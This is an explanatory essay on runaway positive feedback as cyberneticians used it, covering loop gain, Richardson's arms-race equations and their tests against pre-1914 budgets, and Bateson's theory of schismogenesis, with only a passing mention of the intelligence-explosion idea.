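# Runaway positive feedback as a picture of danger in cybernetics, and its link to the intelligence explosion

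## What is positive feedback, and when does it run away?

Positive feedback is a process in which a change in some quantity has effects that push that quantity further in the same direction. It is why a microphone howls when it is too close to its own loudspeaker. Between the 1930s and the 1960s, several scientists, most of them in or near the field of cybernetics, used the idea to explain how arms races, feuds, economic slumps and population growth can end in ruin that nobody wanted. In an arms race, each side reacts to the other's last move, and the reaction provokes a bigger one. On this view, the remedy is to weaken the reactions or counter them with an opposing effect. The later conjecture of an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines improve at an accelerating pace, looks like a similar process, but despite the resemblance it is unclear how much the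 conjecture owes to the cyberneticians.

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues coined the name in 1947 from the Greek word for a steersman, and Wiener introduced it to the public in *Cybernetics* (1948). "Governor", the name for the device that steadies a steam engine's speed, comes from the same Greek root, and Wiener considered James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 article on governors the first significant paper on feedback.

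Cybernetics developed largely at ten conferences that the Josiah Macy Foundation held between March 1946 and April 1953, chaired by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann met there with the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist, joined in 1949, became editor of the proceedings and persuaded the group to adopt Wiener's word "cybernetics" as its title. The first meeting was called "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems", so society was on the agenda from the start, but according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the conferences, no economist or political scientist ever attended one.

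### Loops that correct and loops that add

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a change in one quantity comes back to act on that same quantity. The standard example is a household thermostat. The temperature it is set to maintain, say 20 degrees, is its setpoint. When the room cools to 18 degrees, a switch turns the furnace on, and when the room warms to 20 degrees or a little above, the switch turns the furnace off. The fall in temperature leads to a rise by triggering the switch that turns on the furnace. Feedback that opposes a change in this way is negative feedback.

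James Watt's governor does the same for speed. Two balls hang from rods on a spinning shaft. If the engine races, the balls swing outward and their linkage closes the steam valve; if it slows, they drop and the valve opens. Wiener explained that the great merit of such devices is that they make performance depend much less on the load. The thermostat copes with an open window or a cold night without any information about either, because it responds only to the difference between the actual temperature and the set one. He thought of the body as full of similar devices that hold temperature, blood pressure and the acidity of the blood within narrow limits. Physiologists call the result homeostasis. A change of half a degree centigrade in body temperature is usually a sign of illness, and a lasting change of five degrees is hardly compatible with life.

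In the case of the microphone the returning effect has the other sign. A sound enters the microphone, the amplifier strengthens it, the loudspeaker sends it into the room, and part of it reaches the microphone again and adds to what is already there. That is positive feedback, and the word "positive" carries no praise. Older engineering texts call it regenerative, and later cyberneticians called it deviation-amplifying. (With a long chain of causes it can be hard to see which sign the whole loop has; Magoroh Maruyama popularised a counting rule for this in 1963.)

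### Loop gain

A loop can have positive feedback without running away. Most public-address systems have some positive feedback all the time, but they usually don't howl. To tell whether a loop will run away, engineers use the loop gain, G, which is the size of a change after one trip round the loop divided by its size at the start.

Suppose a kick of size 1 enters a loop with G = 0.5. The first trip around the loop adds 0.5, the second adds 0.25, and the third adds 0.125. The total is S = 1 + G + G² + G³ + … Everything after the first term is the whole series multiplied by G, so S = 1 + G × S, which gives S = 1/(1 − G). The total is 2 when G = 0.5 and 10 when G = 0.9. In both cases the loop amplifies the kick, but the process comes to rest.

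At G = 1 each return is as large as the last, and above 1 each is larger, so in both cases the total grows without limit. The formula 1/(1 − G) no longer applies, because the series has no finite sum (for G = 1.1 the formula would give −10, which is nonsense).

| Loop gain G | Total after 10 trips | Total after 50 trips | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 9.95 | 10 |
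| 1.0 | 11 | 51 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | about 1,280 | no limit |

Runaway is the growth of a deviation without limit inside the model. It requires positive feedback with a loop gain of at least 1. Near that threshold, small changes in gain have large effects. Raising the gain from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final total, and a sound engineer who turns the volume up by about 11 per cent raises it from 0.9 to the threshold of 1. Reducing the gain below 1 is enough to stop a runaway, even if the loop remains.

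The cyberneticians understood this threshold. In October 1948 McCulloch and Pitts, in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, gave three cases for a circuit that oscillates. Below a gain of one the feedback can regulate, at one the disturbance persists, and above one it grows. (They print the ratio with the initial disturbance on top, but the rest of the passage only makes sense with the returning disturbance there.) Wiener had a more general formula. He took a motor with amplification A, fed a fraction λ of its output back, and subtracted it from the input, which gives the whole system a response of A/(1 + λA). If the returning signal adds to the input instead, the response is A/(1 − λA), which has the same form as 1/(1 − G), with λA as the loop gain. His full test for stability is more complicated because A varies with the frequency of the signal. If a system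 fails that test, he wrote, the feedback will "certainly produce something catastrophic", by which he meant an oscillation that grows without restraint.

### Amplification against damping

Many processes don't go round in separate trips. An arms budget or a population changes more or less continuously, and for these the simplest model is an equation for the rate of change:

dx/dt = (k − a)x

Here x is the deviation, dx/dt is the speed at which it changes, k is the rate of amplification and a is the rate of damping. Damping covers anything that weakens the loop, such as cost, exhaustion or scarcity. The solution is exponential, so a deviation that starts at x₀ has size x₀e^((k − a)t) after time t. If k is 10 per cent a year and damping is 7 per cent, the deviation grows at 3 per cent a year and doubles roughly every 23 years. With the same amplification but 12 per cent damping, the deviation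 shrinks and halves about every 35 years.

Adding a steady outside push s, so that dx/dt = s + (k − a)x, shows how closely the two versions of the model are related. If damping is stronger than amplification, x settles at s/(a − k). Without amplification, it would settle at s/a. The first value is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − k/a), which is the earlier formula with k/a in place of G. With amplification at 10 per cent and damping at 12 per cent, the loop gain is 0.83 and the push has six times the effect it would have without amplification. Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for an arms race work on the same principle, with two nations instead of one quantity.

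### Why real runaways stop

Nothing grows for ever, and a howling loudspeaker settles almost at once at a fixed loudness. The equation leaves this out because it treats k and a as constants, whereas in real systems they change as x grows. The loudspeaker's amplifier can deliver only so much power, so beyond some level it saturates, meaning that extra input produces little extra output, and the loop gain falls until it reaches 1. Wiener illustrated this with an organ pipe. At certain air speeds, silence in the pipe is unstable, and the slightest disturbance draws energy from the air stream into the vibration. Up to a point, the vibration increases its own energy supply. But the losses also grow, by a different law, and the note settles at the loudness where the energy coming in equals the energy going out.

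The equation can include saturation if the amplification falls linearly as x approaches a ceiling M, so that k becomes k(1 − x/M). Growth then stops at x = M(1 − a/k), which is 30 per cent of M with the earlier figures of 10 and 7 per cent.

A runaway can also end because the system breaks. McCulloch and Pitts gave these two outcomes for a gain above one. Either the oscillations grow until they destroy the system, or the gain drops to one as they grow and they continue at the larger size. Krippendorff's dictionary entry *Deviation Amplifying Feedback* adds a third outcome, in which the loop forces the system to change its structure. For example, two firms in a price war might merge, and would then no longer be rivals reacting to each other.

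The model is limited as a warning because the balance of k and a determines whether a small deviation will grow, but not where the growth ends. Two armed states could end up in an expensive stalemate or a war. To predict which, a theorist needs to know what happens when the deviation becomes large, which the linear equation can't show.

Negative feedback can also fail, by overshooting into oscillation rather than running away in one direction. If a correction arrives late or is too strong, it carries the system past the target, the next correction throws it back further still, and the swings widen. This can happen in a ship's steering engine or a badly designed thermostat. The two failures are mathematically related, because a delay can turn opposition into reinforcement for signals of certain frequencies. McCulloch and Pitts called it the "intrinsic disease" of negative feedbacks that they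 cease to be negative. An oscillating device still has a target, unlike a howling microphone, and an engineer can often fix it by adding damping or speeding up the correction.

### Purpose as negative feedback

That last difference was part of the field before the field had a name. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed a definition of purpose that applied equally to animals and machines. The paper grew out of wartime work by Wiener and Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, according to the historian Andrew Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between a present state and a goal.

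Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour by successive division, starting with any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. This definition includes a torpedo that seeks its target but excludes a roulette wheel and a clock, since a clock's movement is orderly but has no final state. They then divided purposeful behaviour into kinds with and without feedback, and reserved the old philosophical word "teleological" for the kind with feedback. Such behaviour is guided by the object's present error, so it doesn't require a future event to cause a present one.

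They noted that engineers used "feedback" in two senses. In the positive kind, found in amplifiers, part of the output returns with the same sign as the input, and they wrote that it "adds to the input signals, it does not correct them". They set this sense aside and used the word only for the negative kind. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", because an object that is to reach a goal needs signals from the goal at some time. This seems slightly inconsistent with their own example of a snake striking at a frog, which they classed as purposeful but without feedback because the strike is too fast to correct on the way. Presumably the snake gets its signal by seeing the frog before it strikes, but then they are using "negative feedback" rather loosely to include taking aim.

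Their evidence was mostly analogy, though one analogy was striking. Wiener and Bigelow knew that too strong a correction makes a machine swing wildly about its target, and they asked Rosenblueth whether any illness did the same to a person. He immediately named one that occurs in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. These patients may be still at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings further and further until the water spills. Wiener and Rosenblueth later sought more quantitative evidence by studying rhythmic muscle contractions in cats. They calculated from the properties of the nerve circuit that the rhythm should be about 13.9 beats a second, and mostly observed rates between 12 and 17. Wiener thought the agreement was excellent, but he was still repeating the work when he described it.

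The 1943 definition linked goals with stability. It defined a machine with a purpose as one that reduced its own error, which is what a stabiliser does. The classification left out positive feedback, so a runaway looked like what happens when nothing is in control. McCulloch still linked goals with stability in 1953, when he summed up the Macy conferences at the last of them. He described negative feedback as fixing a state for the system to seek, and positive feedback as tending to extreme deviation or growing oscillation unless the gain falls as the signal grows.

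Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined purposeful machines but did not claim that such machines are safe. Their leading example was a weapon, a homing torpedo, which does its damage when its negative feedback works. But the dangers that people thought of first after living through a world war were quarrels that fed on themselves, and the vocabulary of gain and damping seemed to fit these. McCulloch and Pitts hoped in 1948 for a world society with enough negative feedback to prevent "another and perhaps last holocaust", and for time to learn how to lower the gain in the circuits that build up to open aggression. They admitted that collecting the data to test such ideas on human groups would take years. Richardson had been studying one of those circuits, the arms race, since the 1930s.

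## What did Richardson's arms-race equations show?

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker known for his work on weather forecasting, put forward the idea behind his arms-race equations in 1919, almost thirty years before cybernetics had a name. He was working for the Meteorological Office when the First World War began. Watson (2026), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, describes how he sidestepped requests to locate guns from earth tremors and later resigned to join the Friends Ambulance Unit. While he was an ambulance driver in France, he drafted a book on forecasting the weather by calculation and started an essay, *The Mathematical Psychology of War* (1919). According to MacTutor's *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, he assumed in the essay that the rate at which one nation's warlike activity grows depends on its opponent's current activity.

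Richardson went back to the Meteorological Office after the war but resigned again in 1920, when it became part of the Air Ministry. From then on he taught for a living and did much of his research in his spare time. Gleditsch (2020), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, reports that he returned to the study of war in the 1930s, as politics worsened. Richardson (1939) set out the theory in the 91-page *Generalized foreign politics*, subtitled "a study in group psychology". A year later he retired early and turned down a chair in meteorology so that he could study war full time. He issued his longer book, *Arms and Insecurity*, on microfilm in 1947 and 1949, but no publisher printed it until 1960, seven years after his death. Richardson wasn't a cybernetician, but people in the field took up his work, and Bateson used the equations in his own theory of rivalry.

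### The equations

Let x be the first nation's level of arms and y the second's. Richardson's equations for how fast each level changes are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The constant k measures how strongly the first nation reacts to the other's arms. If k is 0.8 and the other side has 10 units of arms, the reaction alone adds 8 units a year. The constant a stands for fatigue and expense, and the damping term, ax, grows with the nation's own arms. The last term, g, is grievance, a constant push that would be there even if the opponent had no arms. It is positive for a dissatisfied nation and negative for a contented one. The constants l, b and h are the second nation's equivalents of k, a and g.

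No country's name appears in the equations because, as Richardson (1951) explained in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, he supposed the motives to be common to mankind, though the constants may differ from nation to nation. The general idea was older. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that Lord Grey, Britain's Foreign Secretary in 1914, had blamed the war on armaments that led to more armaments, and that Richardson cited him. Richardson added a way to work out when the process would stop by itself.

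In Richardson's equations, if both sides' arms (x and y) and grievances (g and h) are all zero, they stay at zero, a condition he called "permanent peace by disarmament and satisfaction". Mutual disarmament without satisfaction doesn't last, because the grievances still push both sides to rearm. If only one side disarms, it begins to rearm in reaction to the other side's weapons.

### When the race runs away

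The stability condition follows from the loop gain. Suppose the second nation's arms stay fixed at y. The first nation's arms then settle where ky − ax + g = 0, which is at x = (ky + g)/a. One extra unit of y therefore adds k/a units to x in the end. By the same reasoning, one extra unit of x adds l/b units to y. A change that has gone all the way round the loop comes back kl/(ab) times as large. That is the loop gain, and it is below 1 when

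ab > kl.

Real nations react to each other all the time and don't take turns, so this is only a heuristic argument, but the exact derivation gives the same condition. Let X and Y be the distances of x and y from the balance point, the pair of levels at which neither side changes. The constants g and h then cancel, which leaves dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Try a solution in which both distances change in proportion to e^(λt). Substituting it gives (λ + a)(λ + b) = kl, or

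λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0.

Both roots are real. They add up to −(a + b), which is negative, and their product is ab − kl. If ab is larger than kl, the product is positive, so both roots are negative and every deviation dies away. If ab is smaller than kl, one root is positive and the deviation grows exponentially. (At exact equality one root is zero, and positive grievances then produce steady growth that doesn't accelerate.)

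This condition does not depend on the grievance terms, g and h, but the balance point does. It is at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl).

For example, if two identical nations with a = b = 1 and g = h = 2 start with equal arms, x and y stay equal and both equations reduce to dx/dt = (k − 1)x + 2. With k = 0.8, each side settles at 2/0.2 = 10. Without any reaction (k = 0), each would settle at 2, so the loop multiplies the effect of grievance by five. With k = 1.1, there is no equilibrium above zero. Starting from zero, each side's arms follow 20(e^(0.1t) − 1), reaching about 34 after ten years and 128 after twenty.

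If both nations are instead contented, with g = h = −2, and k stays at 1.1, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.1x − 2, which has a balance point at x = 20. Both sides race when x is above this threshold and disarm when it is below, because contentment then outweighs the excess of reaction over fatigue.

| Years | k = 0.8, g = 2, start at 0 | k = 1.1, g = 2, start at 0 | k = 1.1, g = −2, start at 19 | k = 1.1, g = −2, start at 21 |
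|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 21 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 34 | 17.3 | 22.7 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 128 | 12.6 | 27.4 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 382 | 0 | 40.1 |

The central result is that grievance does not determine whether an arms race is stable. Doubling the grievance in the stable case moves the balance point from 10 to 20, but no level of grievance makes that pair run away. In the unstable case, cutting g from 2 to 0.02 only delays when each side reaches 128 units, from year 20 to about year 65, whereas cutting k from 1.1 to 0.9 makes the race settle at 20. The last column shows an accelerating arms race between two nations with no grievance at all. Grievance does help determine, along with the starting level of arms, whether an unstable pair runs away upwards or slides down to disarmament.

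Richardson thought this was close to real life. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes his view that much of what people blame as aggressive intention is really defensiveness. In his notation, they mistake k for g. If he was right, each government sees the other's fear as malice, and appeals to stop being aggressive don't address that fear.

Richardson wrote that the equations show only how people would act if they "did not stop to think", not how governments have to act. The encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry* interprets the remark as a statement of method. In this interpretation, he left out strategy and prudence to get a crude model that he could solve, and expected others to build on it. The remark also means that k isn't a constant of nature, because a government that does stop to think can lower it.

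### What the result depends on

Whether an arms race runs away depends on what each nation reacts to. Richardson also tried a version in which each nation responds to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. The first equation becomes dx/dt = K(y − x) − ax + g, which is the original with K in place of k and a + K in place of a. The loop gain is then KL/((a + K)(b + L)). This is below 1 for any positive values of the constants, so an arms race between two nations that only want to keep level with each other can't run away, however strongly they react to the gap.

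Richardson rejected this version as an adequate description because arms races do occur, though he had no doubt that rivalry has some effect. His argument seems a bit hasty, because a stable pair that starts from a low level also arms for years before reaching its balance point, as the first column of the table shows, and this would look like an arms race to people at the time. A runaway differs in that the yearly increases get larger. Richardson knew this, and in *Arms and Insecurity* he treated acceleration, more than speed, as the sign of danger.

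The number of nations matters too. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. If three identical nations have a = 1 and each reacts to each of the others with k = 0.6, any two of them alone would settle down. With all three, each nation faces two rivals, so its total reaction is 1.2, which is more than a, and the group runs away.

A third party can also prevent a runaway. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues) models a peacekeeper whose involvement rises with the other two parties' aggression and reduces the aggression of both. In the paper's example, the reaction constants are twice the size of the fatigue constants, so hostility between the two parties alone would run away. The peacekeeper adds negative feedback in the cyberneticians' sense, which keeps hostility within limits, though it still rises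 and falls in endless cycles.

### The test on the years before 1914

To test the equations, Richardson had to decide what x and y measure. The first difficulty was that x and y can become negative in the model when both nations are contented, but a nation cannot have a negative number of weapons. So in a 1938 letter to *Nature* he redefined x as threats minus co-operation. He measured threats by annual defence budgets, U for one side and V for the other, and co-operation by trade, which he provisionally treated as constant.

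He took France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. Because the two alliances were of similar size, he assumed that k = l and a = b. Adding the two equations then gives

d(U + V)/dt = (k − a)(U + V − T).

Here T is a constant that combines co-operation and grievance. If the equation is right, a plot of the yearly increase in total spending against total spending should be a straight line. Its slope is k − a, and it crosses zero at T, the threshold above which spending accelerates.

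*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reprints the budgets, which give the following totals in millions of pounds. The last two columns come from simple arithmetic on those budgets.

| Year | Total for the four powers | Excess over £195m | Franco-Russian lead over the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199.2 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| 1910 | 204.8 | 9.8 | 34.0 |
| 1911 | 214.9 | 19.9 | 40.7 |
| 1912 | 238.7 | 43.7 | 51.3 |
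| 1913 | 289.0 | 94.0 | 44.4 |

The five totals give four yearly increases, which lie very close to a line with a slope of about 0.73 a year. A positive slope means that reaction outweighed fatigue, so the pair was unstable. The lecture notes put the threshold at about £195 million. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes Richardson's own figure of £194 million, which he described as the defence spending that the good will between the alliances would just have covered. The four powers spent £199 million in 1909, and in his view that was how the race to the First World War began. Total spending rose by 45 per cent in four years, but the excess over the threshold more than doubled every year.

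Richardson was "incredulous" about the fit and checked it for a simple mistake. He concluded that foreign politics in those years had a "rather machine-like quality". He suggested in *Arms and Insecurity* that a slightly smaller arms build-up might have averted the war.

That is a lot to conclude from four points, since a straight line has two adjustable constants and only two points are left to test it. The threshold and the 1909 spending differ by less than 3 per cent, which may well be smaller than the uncertainty in the budgets of the time. Combining the nations' budgets also hides differences between them. Germany's budget fell slightly between 1909 and 1911 while France's rose by £8.5 million, which doesn't look much like a reaction. Richardson defended combining the budgets because it smooths the statistics. It does, but the smoothing may account for some of the machine-like quality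 that impressed him.

### Does a straight line prove a reaction?

A more serious objection is that the line would look the same if neither side had paid any attention to the other. Suppose that each alliance's spending feeds on itself, because arms firms and ministries use this year's budget to press for a bigger one next year. Then dx/dt = cx + g and dy/dt = cy + h, with no reaction terms. Adding them gives

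d(x + y)/dt = c(x + y) + g + h,

which has the same form as Richardson's sum, with c in place of k − a. The slope of 0.73 could be either. Smith describes this as an identification problem, meaning that different models lead to the same observations, and adds another possibility: both sides may be responding to some third country.

The difference between the two sides' budgets can help to tell the explanations apart. Subtracting Richardson's equations, still with k = l and a = b, gives

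d(x − y)/dt = −(k + a)(x − y) + g − h.

So if the sides react to each other, the gap between them should approach a fixed value in smaller and smaller steps. If each side's spending stimulates its own growth, the gap should normally widen faster and faster. In the table above, the Franco-Russian lead grows by about £3 million, £7 million and £11 million, then shrinks by £7 million. The first three steps look like self-stimulation. The last fits neither model well, although Germany's jump of £27 million in 1913 looks like an attempt to catch up.

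Wagner, Perkins and Taagepera (1975) complained that researchers usually tested only the sum and ignored the difference, so they worked out the full solution and applied it to Richardson's data for 1907–1914. The data agreed with the arms-race model, but a simpler model of self-stimulation could also explain them. A treaty or a calmer response abroad would weaken a loop that runs between the alliances. But if each country has its own separate loop, the remedy lies in domestic politics, and restraint by the other side might achieve nothing. Self-stimulation is still positive feedback, so the objection casts more doubt on Richardson's account of who was reacting to whom than on the idea of a runaway.

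### Can grievance be kept out of the loop?

The equations also treat grievance and reaction as separate, but a government that hates or covets its neighbour is likely to respond more strongly to each new battleship than one that merely feels unsafe. If so, k depends on g, and the stability condition is no longer independent of grievance.

Suppose that in the earlier example a stays at 1, but k becomes 0.7 + 0.05g. With g = 2, k is 0.8 and the race settles at 10, as before. With g = 8, k rises to 1.1 and the race runs away. A worsening quarrel can then make a stable pair unstable, which cannot happen in Richardson's equations when k is a constant that doesn't depend on g.

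Richardson's remark about defensiveness shows how hard it is to separate the two terms in practice. A link between them doesn't remove the threshold, since the stability condition ab > kl still applies at any given moment. But it weakens the practical conclusion that statesmen should work on reactions and leave the quarrels alone, because settling a quarrel might be the easiest way to lower k. In a 1967 critique of the model, the political scientist William Caspary pointed out that Richardson had also underestimated how far high spending damps further increases. The same kind of saturation stops a loudspeaker's howl from growing without limit, and it means that the exponential curve can't be trusted far beyond the data.

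### The record since Richardson

After 1960 researchers fitted the equations to many conflicts, and the economist Kenneth Boulding suggested the name "Richardson processes" for processes of this kind. In *The Vietnam War as a Richardson Process*, Lowe and Alcock (1969) applied the equations to a war still in progress, using total casualties instead of arms spending. They got a straight line with one sharp change of slope, which they linked to incidents in the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964 and at Pleiku in February 1965. They counted this as confirmation. But a sceptic could say that if an equation for arms budgets fits casualties just as well, after allowing for a break, it fits almost anything that accelerates.

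Direct tests look for a statistical link between one country's military spending and its rival's earlier spending. Smith reports that most surveys find only limited evidence in such data for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan were one of the better cases. Their spending between 1962 and 1997 showed more sign of a steady action and reaction, but the relation seemed to break down after 1997, about when both countries went nuclear. The timing suggests that k and a stay constant only as long as the military situation does.

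Failures are hard to interpret too. To test the theory, a researcher has to choose a measure of arms, an exchange rate, a time lag and a list of other influences, and Smith notes that the results are sensitive to many of these choices. A bad fit may come from the choices rather than the theory, and a determined believer can keep changing them until the fit is good. Richardson didn't say enough about his constants to settle such disputes. The same term, −ax, could represent fatigue, as he thought, or bureaucratic inertia, or the speed at which a government approaches the level of arms it wants.

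Beckmann and colleagues reached a harsher verdict, but they tested Richardson's equations on the escalation of a conflict rather than an arms race. They studied the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, along with the years just before and after it, using a database of news events that scores each hostile or friendly act between −10 and 10. The running total of these scores served as the level of hostility. If the equations held, a country's daily acts should depend on its rival's running total, through the reaction term, and on its own, through the fatigue term. Each rival's total helped to predict the other country's acts in all three periods, but a country's own total didn't help to predict its own acts in any of them. The test therefore found evidence of reaction but not of the damping that fatigue should provide. The economists concluded that the equations are of limited use for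 modelling how conflicts escalate, but said that this need not affect their original use for arms races.

Smith compares the equations to supply and demand curves, which help economists think about a market even when nobody expects the curves to hold exactly. This seems a fair defence of using the model to ask questions. But a warning of runaway requires believing that a particular pair of countries is past the threshold, and the model is a weak basis for that belief.

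### Do arms races lead to war?

Nothing in the equations represents a decision to fight. Spending goes to infinity, and a critic, Professor Piaggio, objected that infinite spending looks more like bankruptcy than war. Richardson replied in *Arms and Insecurity* that he knew of no state that an arms race had bankrupted. He added that mutual threats strain diplomacy so much that people feel relief when war breaks out. That may be true of 1914, but it doesn't specify the level of arms at which to expect war.

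Richardson had little evidence of a general link between arms races and war. Historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of the 84 wars he counted between 1820 and 1929. He suspected they had missed some, since few of them looked at the statistics. Even so, most wars in that period probably began in some other way.

He also asked whether trade could have restrained the arms race that followed the slump of 1929–1933, when international trade collapsed. He estimated that trade would have had to grow two and a half times as fast as it had fallen to reduce the excess of reaction over fatigue to zero. He assumed simple proportion, but the estimate suggests that even a remedy that works in the equations may have to be implausibly large.

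The modern debate took off in 1979, when the political scientist Michael Wallace argued that arms races were very likely to end in war. Critics attacked his choice of cases and his methods, and others could not reproduce his results. Gleditsch describes the dispute as heated and partly ideological. He credits a review by the political scientist Paul Diehl with showing how later tests improved on Richardson's, notably by including cases with no arms race, but he finds no clear consensus. Many researchers now accept that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they disagree about whether arms races cause wars or whether hostility causes both. If arms races are only a symptom of hostility, slowing them would do little to reduce the danger of war.

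## How did Bateson turn rivalry into a theory of runaway?

Gregory Bateson, the English anthropologist who later attended the Macy conferences, came to the idea of runaway by studying village life in New Guinea. According to the Institute for Intercultural Studies, he began fieldwork among the Iatmul people in 1929 and continued into the 1930s. Iatmul men were proud and harsh and loved a spectacle, while the women were mostly cheerful and co-operative. Bateson wondered what kept the sexes so different, and came to suspect that each encouraged the other. The women's admiration led the men to show off more, which in turn drew the women to gather and admire them.

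Bateson named this kind of process schismogenesis in *Culture Contact and Schismogenesis* (1935). The word literally means the birth of a split, and he used it for the growing differentiation of people or groups through their reactions to each other. He described the process at greater length in *Naven* (1936), a book on the Iatmul, and Bateson (1958) added an epilogue to the second edition. Neither work attracted much attention at first. Thomassen (2010), in *Schismogenesis and schismogenetic processes*, credits what fame the concept has to *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, the collection in which Bateson (1972) reprinted the 1935 article.

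Bateson wrote the article in reply to a memorandum by three American anthropologists on how to study contact between cultures. He wanted to widen the subject to include contact between groups within one society, such as the sexes, the old and the young, or aristocrats and commoners. These groups live together more or less in balance, and he thought the forces at work were easier to identify in a quiet case than in a violent one. He compared starting with violent cases to studying gravity by watching houses collapse in an earthquake, which nobody would choose to do.

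### Boasting and bullying

In symmetrical schismogenesis, the two sides want the same thing and behave in the same way. If one clan boasts and the other customarily boasts back, each drives the other to boast more. Bateson's other example was commercial rivalry. He expected symmetrical schismogenesis to end in hostility and the breakdown of the whole system unless something restrained it.

In complementary schismogenesis, the two sides behave in different ways that fit together. When one group is assertive and the other submits, the submission encourages more assertion, which leads to more submission. The same can happen when one side shows off and the other admires, or when one side gives care and the other is helpless. Over time, the personalities on both sides become distorted in opposite directions, and each side comes to blame and resent the other.

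Bateson called a relationship reciprocal if the two sides swap roles, which keeps it in balance. For example, two villages might sell sago (a starch made from palm trees) to each other at different times, so that each is sometimes the buyer and sometimes the seller. If one village always sells sago and the other always sells fish, the relationship is complementary, though not necessarily harmful.

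In a wartime essay on morale, Bateson distinguished the two kinds of schismogenesis by what provokes each side. A symmetrical rival tries harder when the opponent looks strong and relaxes when the opponent turns out to be weak. In a relationship of dominance, the stronger party presses on when the other shows weakness and backs down when the other shows strength, a character he summed up as "bully-coward". He believed the British and Americans were mainly symmetrical, so he advised American newspapers not to play down defeats. If he was right about the two types, a show of weakness would calm a rival but provoke a bully, and a government that mistook one for the other would make matters worse.

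### How much had he observed?

Bateson admitted that his evidence from the Iatmul was thin. To show that the wider contrast between the sexes was reinforcing itself, he could offer only one detail, that men responded to a widow's mourning songs with harsh caricature. He didn't know how the widow reacted to the caricature, so he had seen only one of the two reactions needed for a feedback loop.

Initiation was a better case. The men belonged to two rival halves of the community, and their rivalry was symmetrical, with each half prompting the other to bully the boys more brutally. The bullying also had a complementary side, because the frightened novices, whom the men treated as womanly, brought out the initiators' harshness. The novices later became initiators and treated the next group the same way.

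Bateson added two conditions that narrow the theory. First, something must hold the parties together, such as a common interest or their social position, or presumably they would walk away. Second, the outcome depends more on the emotional meaning of an act than on the act itself. For example, a culture may treat a present as a triumph for the giver, a triumph for the receiver or merely a friendly gesture. Either kind of triumph can start a competition, while a friendly gesture may bring the two people closer. The second condition makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, since an observer has to know what an act means to both parties before predicting whether it will lead to escalation.

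Bateson also expected each side's behaviour to follow an exponential curve over time, if nothing else interfered, because each was reacting to the other's reactions. But he had no measurements of any case, and thought that in most cases nobody would ever get any.

### The Europe of 1935

Bateson applied the idea to politics in the 1935 article, where he described the nations of Europe as far advanced in symmetrical schismogenesis and "ready to fly at each other's throats". He attributed growing hostility between social classes within each nation to complementary schismogenesis. He saw the new dictatorships as an early stage of another complementary process, in which the dictator's associates pushed him into ever greater pride. In *Naven* he suggested studying how far politicians were reacting to their opponents' reactions and how far to the conditions they were supposed to be dealing with.

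Bateson also thought that the more the nations became absorbed in their rivalry, the more they deliberately cut back the trade with each other that might have restrained it. Richardson had provisionally held trade constant. If rivalry instead reduces trade, the restraint weakens as rivalry grows, which lets rivalry grow further in another positive feedback loop. Bateson conceded in a note that he had ignored the effects of the slump, a large omission because the slump would have reduced trade among friendly nations too.

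Bateson's account of Europe was a sketch, and he hoped that simpler cases would one day lead to conclusions that applied to politics. According to Thomassen, he never really returned to the question. Thomassen applies the concept to feuds, arms races, party politics, the wars that followed the attacks of September 2001, and the split between meat eaters and vegans. This breadth is attractive, but it is also a weakness, because many quarrels get worse for reasons that have little to do with the other side's latest move, and we can't identify those quarrels from the word "schismogenesis" alone.

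### The squire who plays cricket

If every boast provoked a bigger one, no society would last long. In *Naven*, Bateson acknowledged that his description of marital breakdown implied that no marriage could succeed. So he needed restraining factors, which correspond to damping or negative feedback. He listed several in the article and more in the book.

The best-known example involves an English squire whose relationship with his villagers is mainly complementary and not always comfortable. Bateson suggested that competing with them on equal terms in the village cricket match once a year might have a "curiously disproportionate effect" on the relationship. He thought perhaps no healthy relationship was purely symmetrical or purely complementary. A second complementary pattern might also help. In a marriage strained by one partner's dominance, an illness can turn bullying into care and bring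 immediate relief.

Dependence is another restraint. A village that sells fish needs one that sells sago, and at some point this need may balance the forces pulling them apart. A common enemy or a shared misfortune can also unite two hostile groups. Bateson wrote that the lion lies down with the lamb "if only it rain hard enough". But he warned that the relationship with the outside enemy is itself liable to schismogenesis and may be harder to control than the original quarrel. The effect also depends on who the enemy is. A war between two capitalist states might reduce the conflict between fascists and communists within each, whereas a war "against Communism" could increase it.

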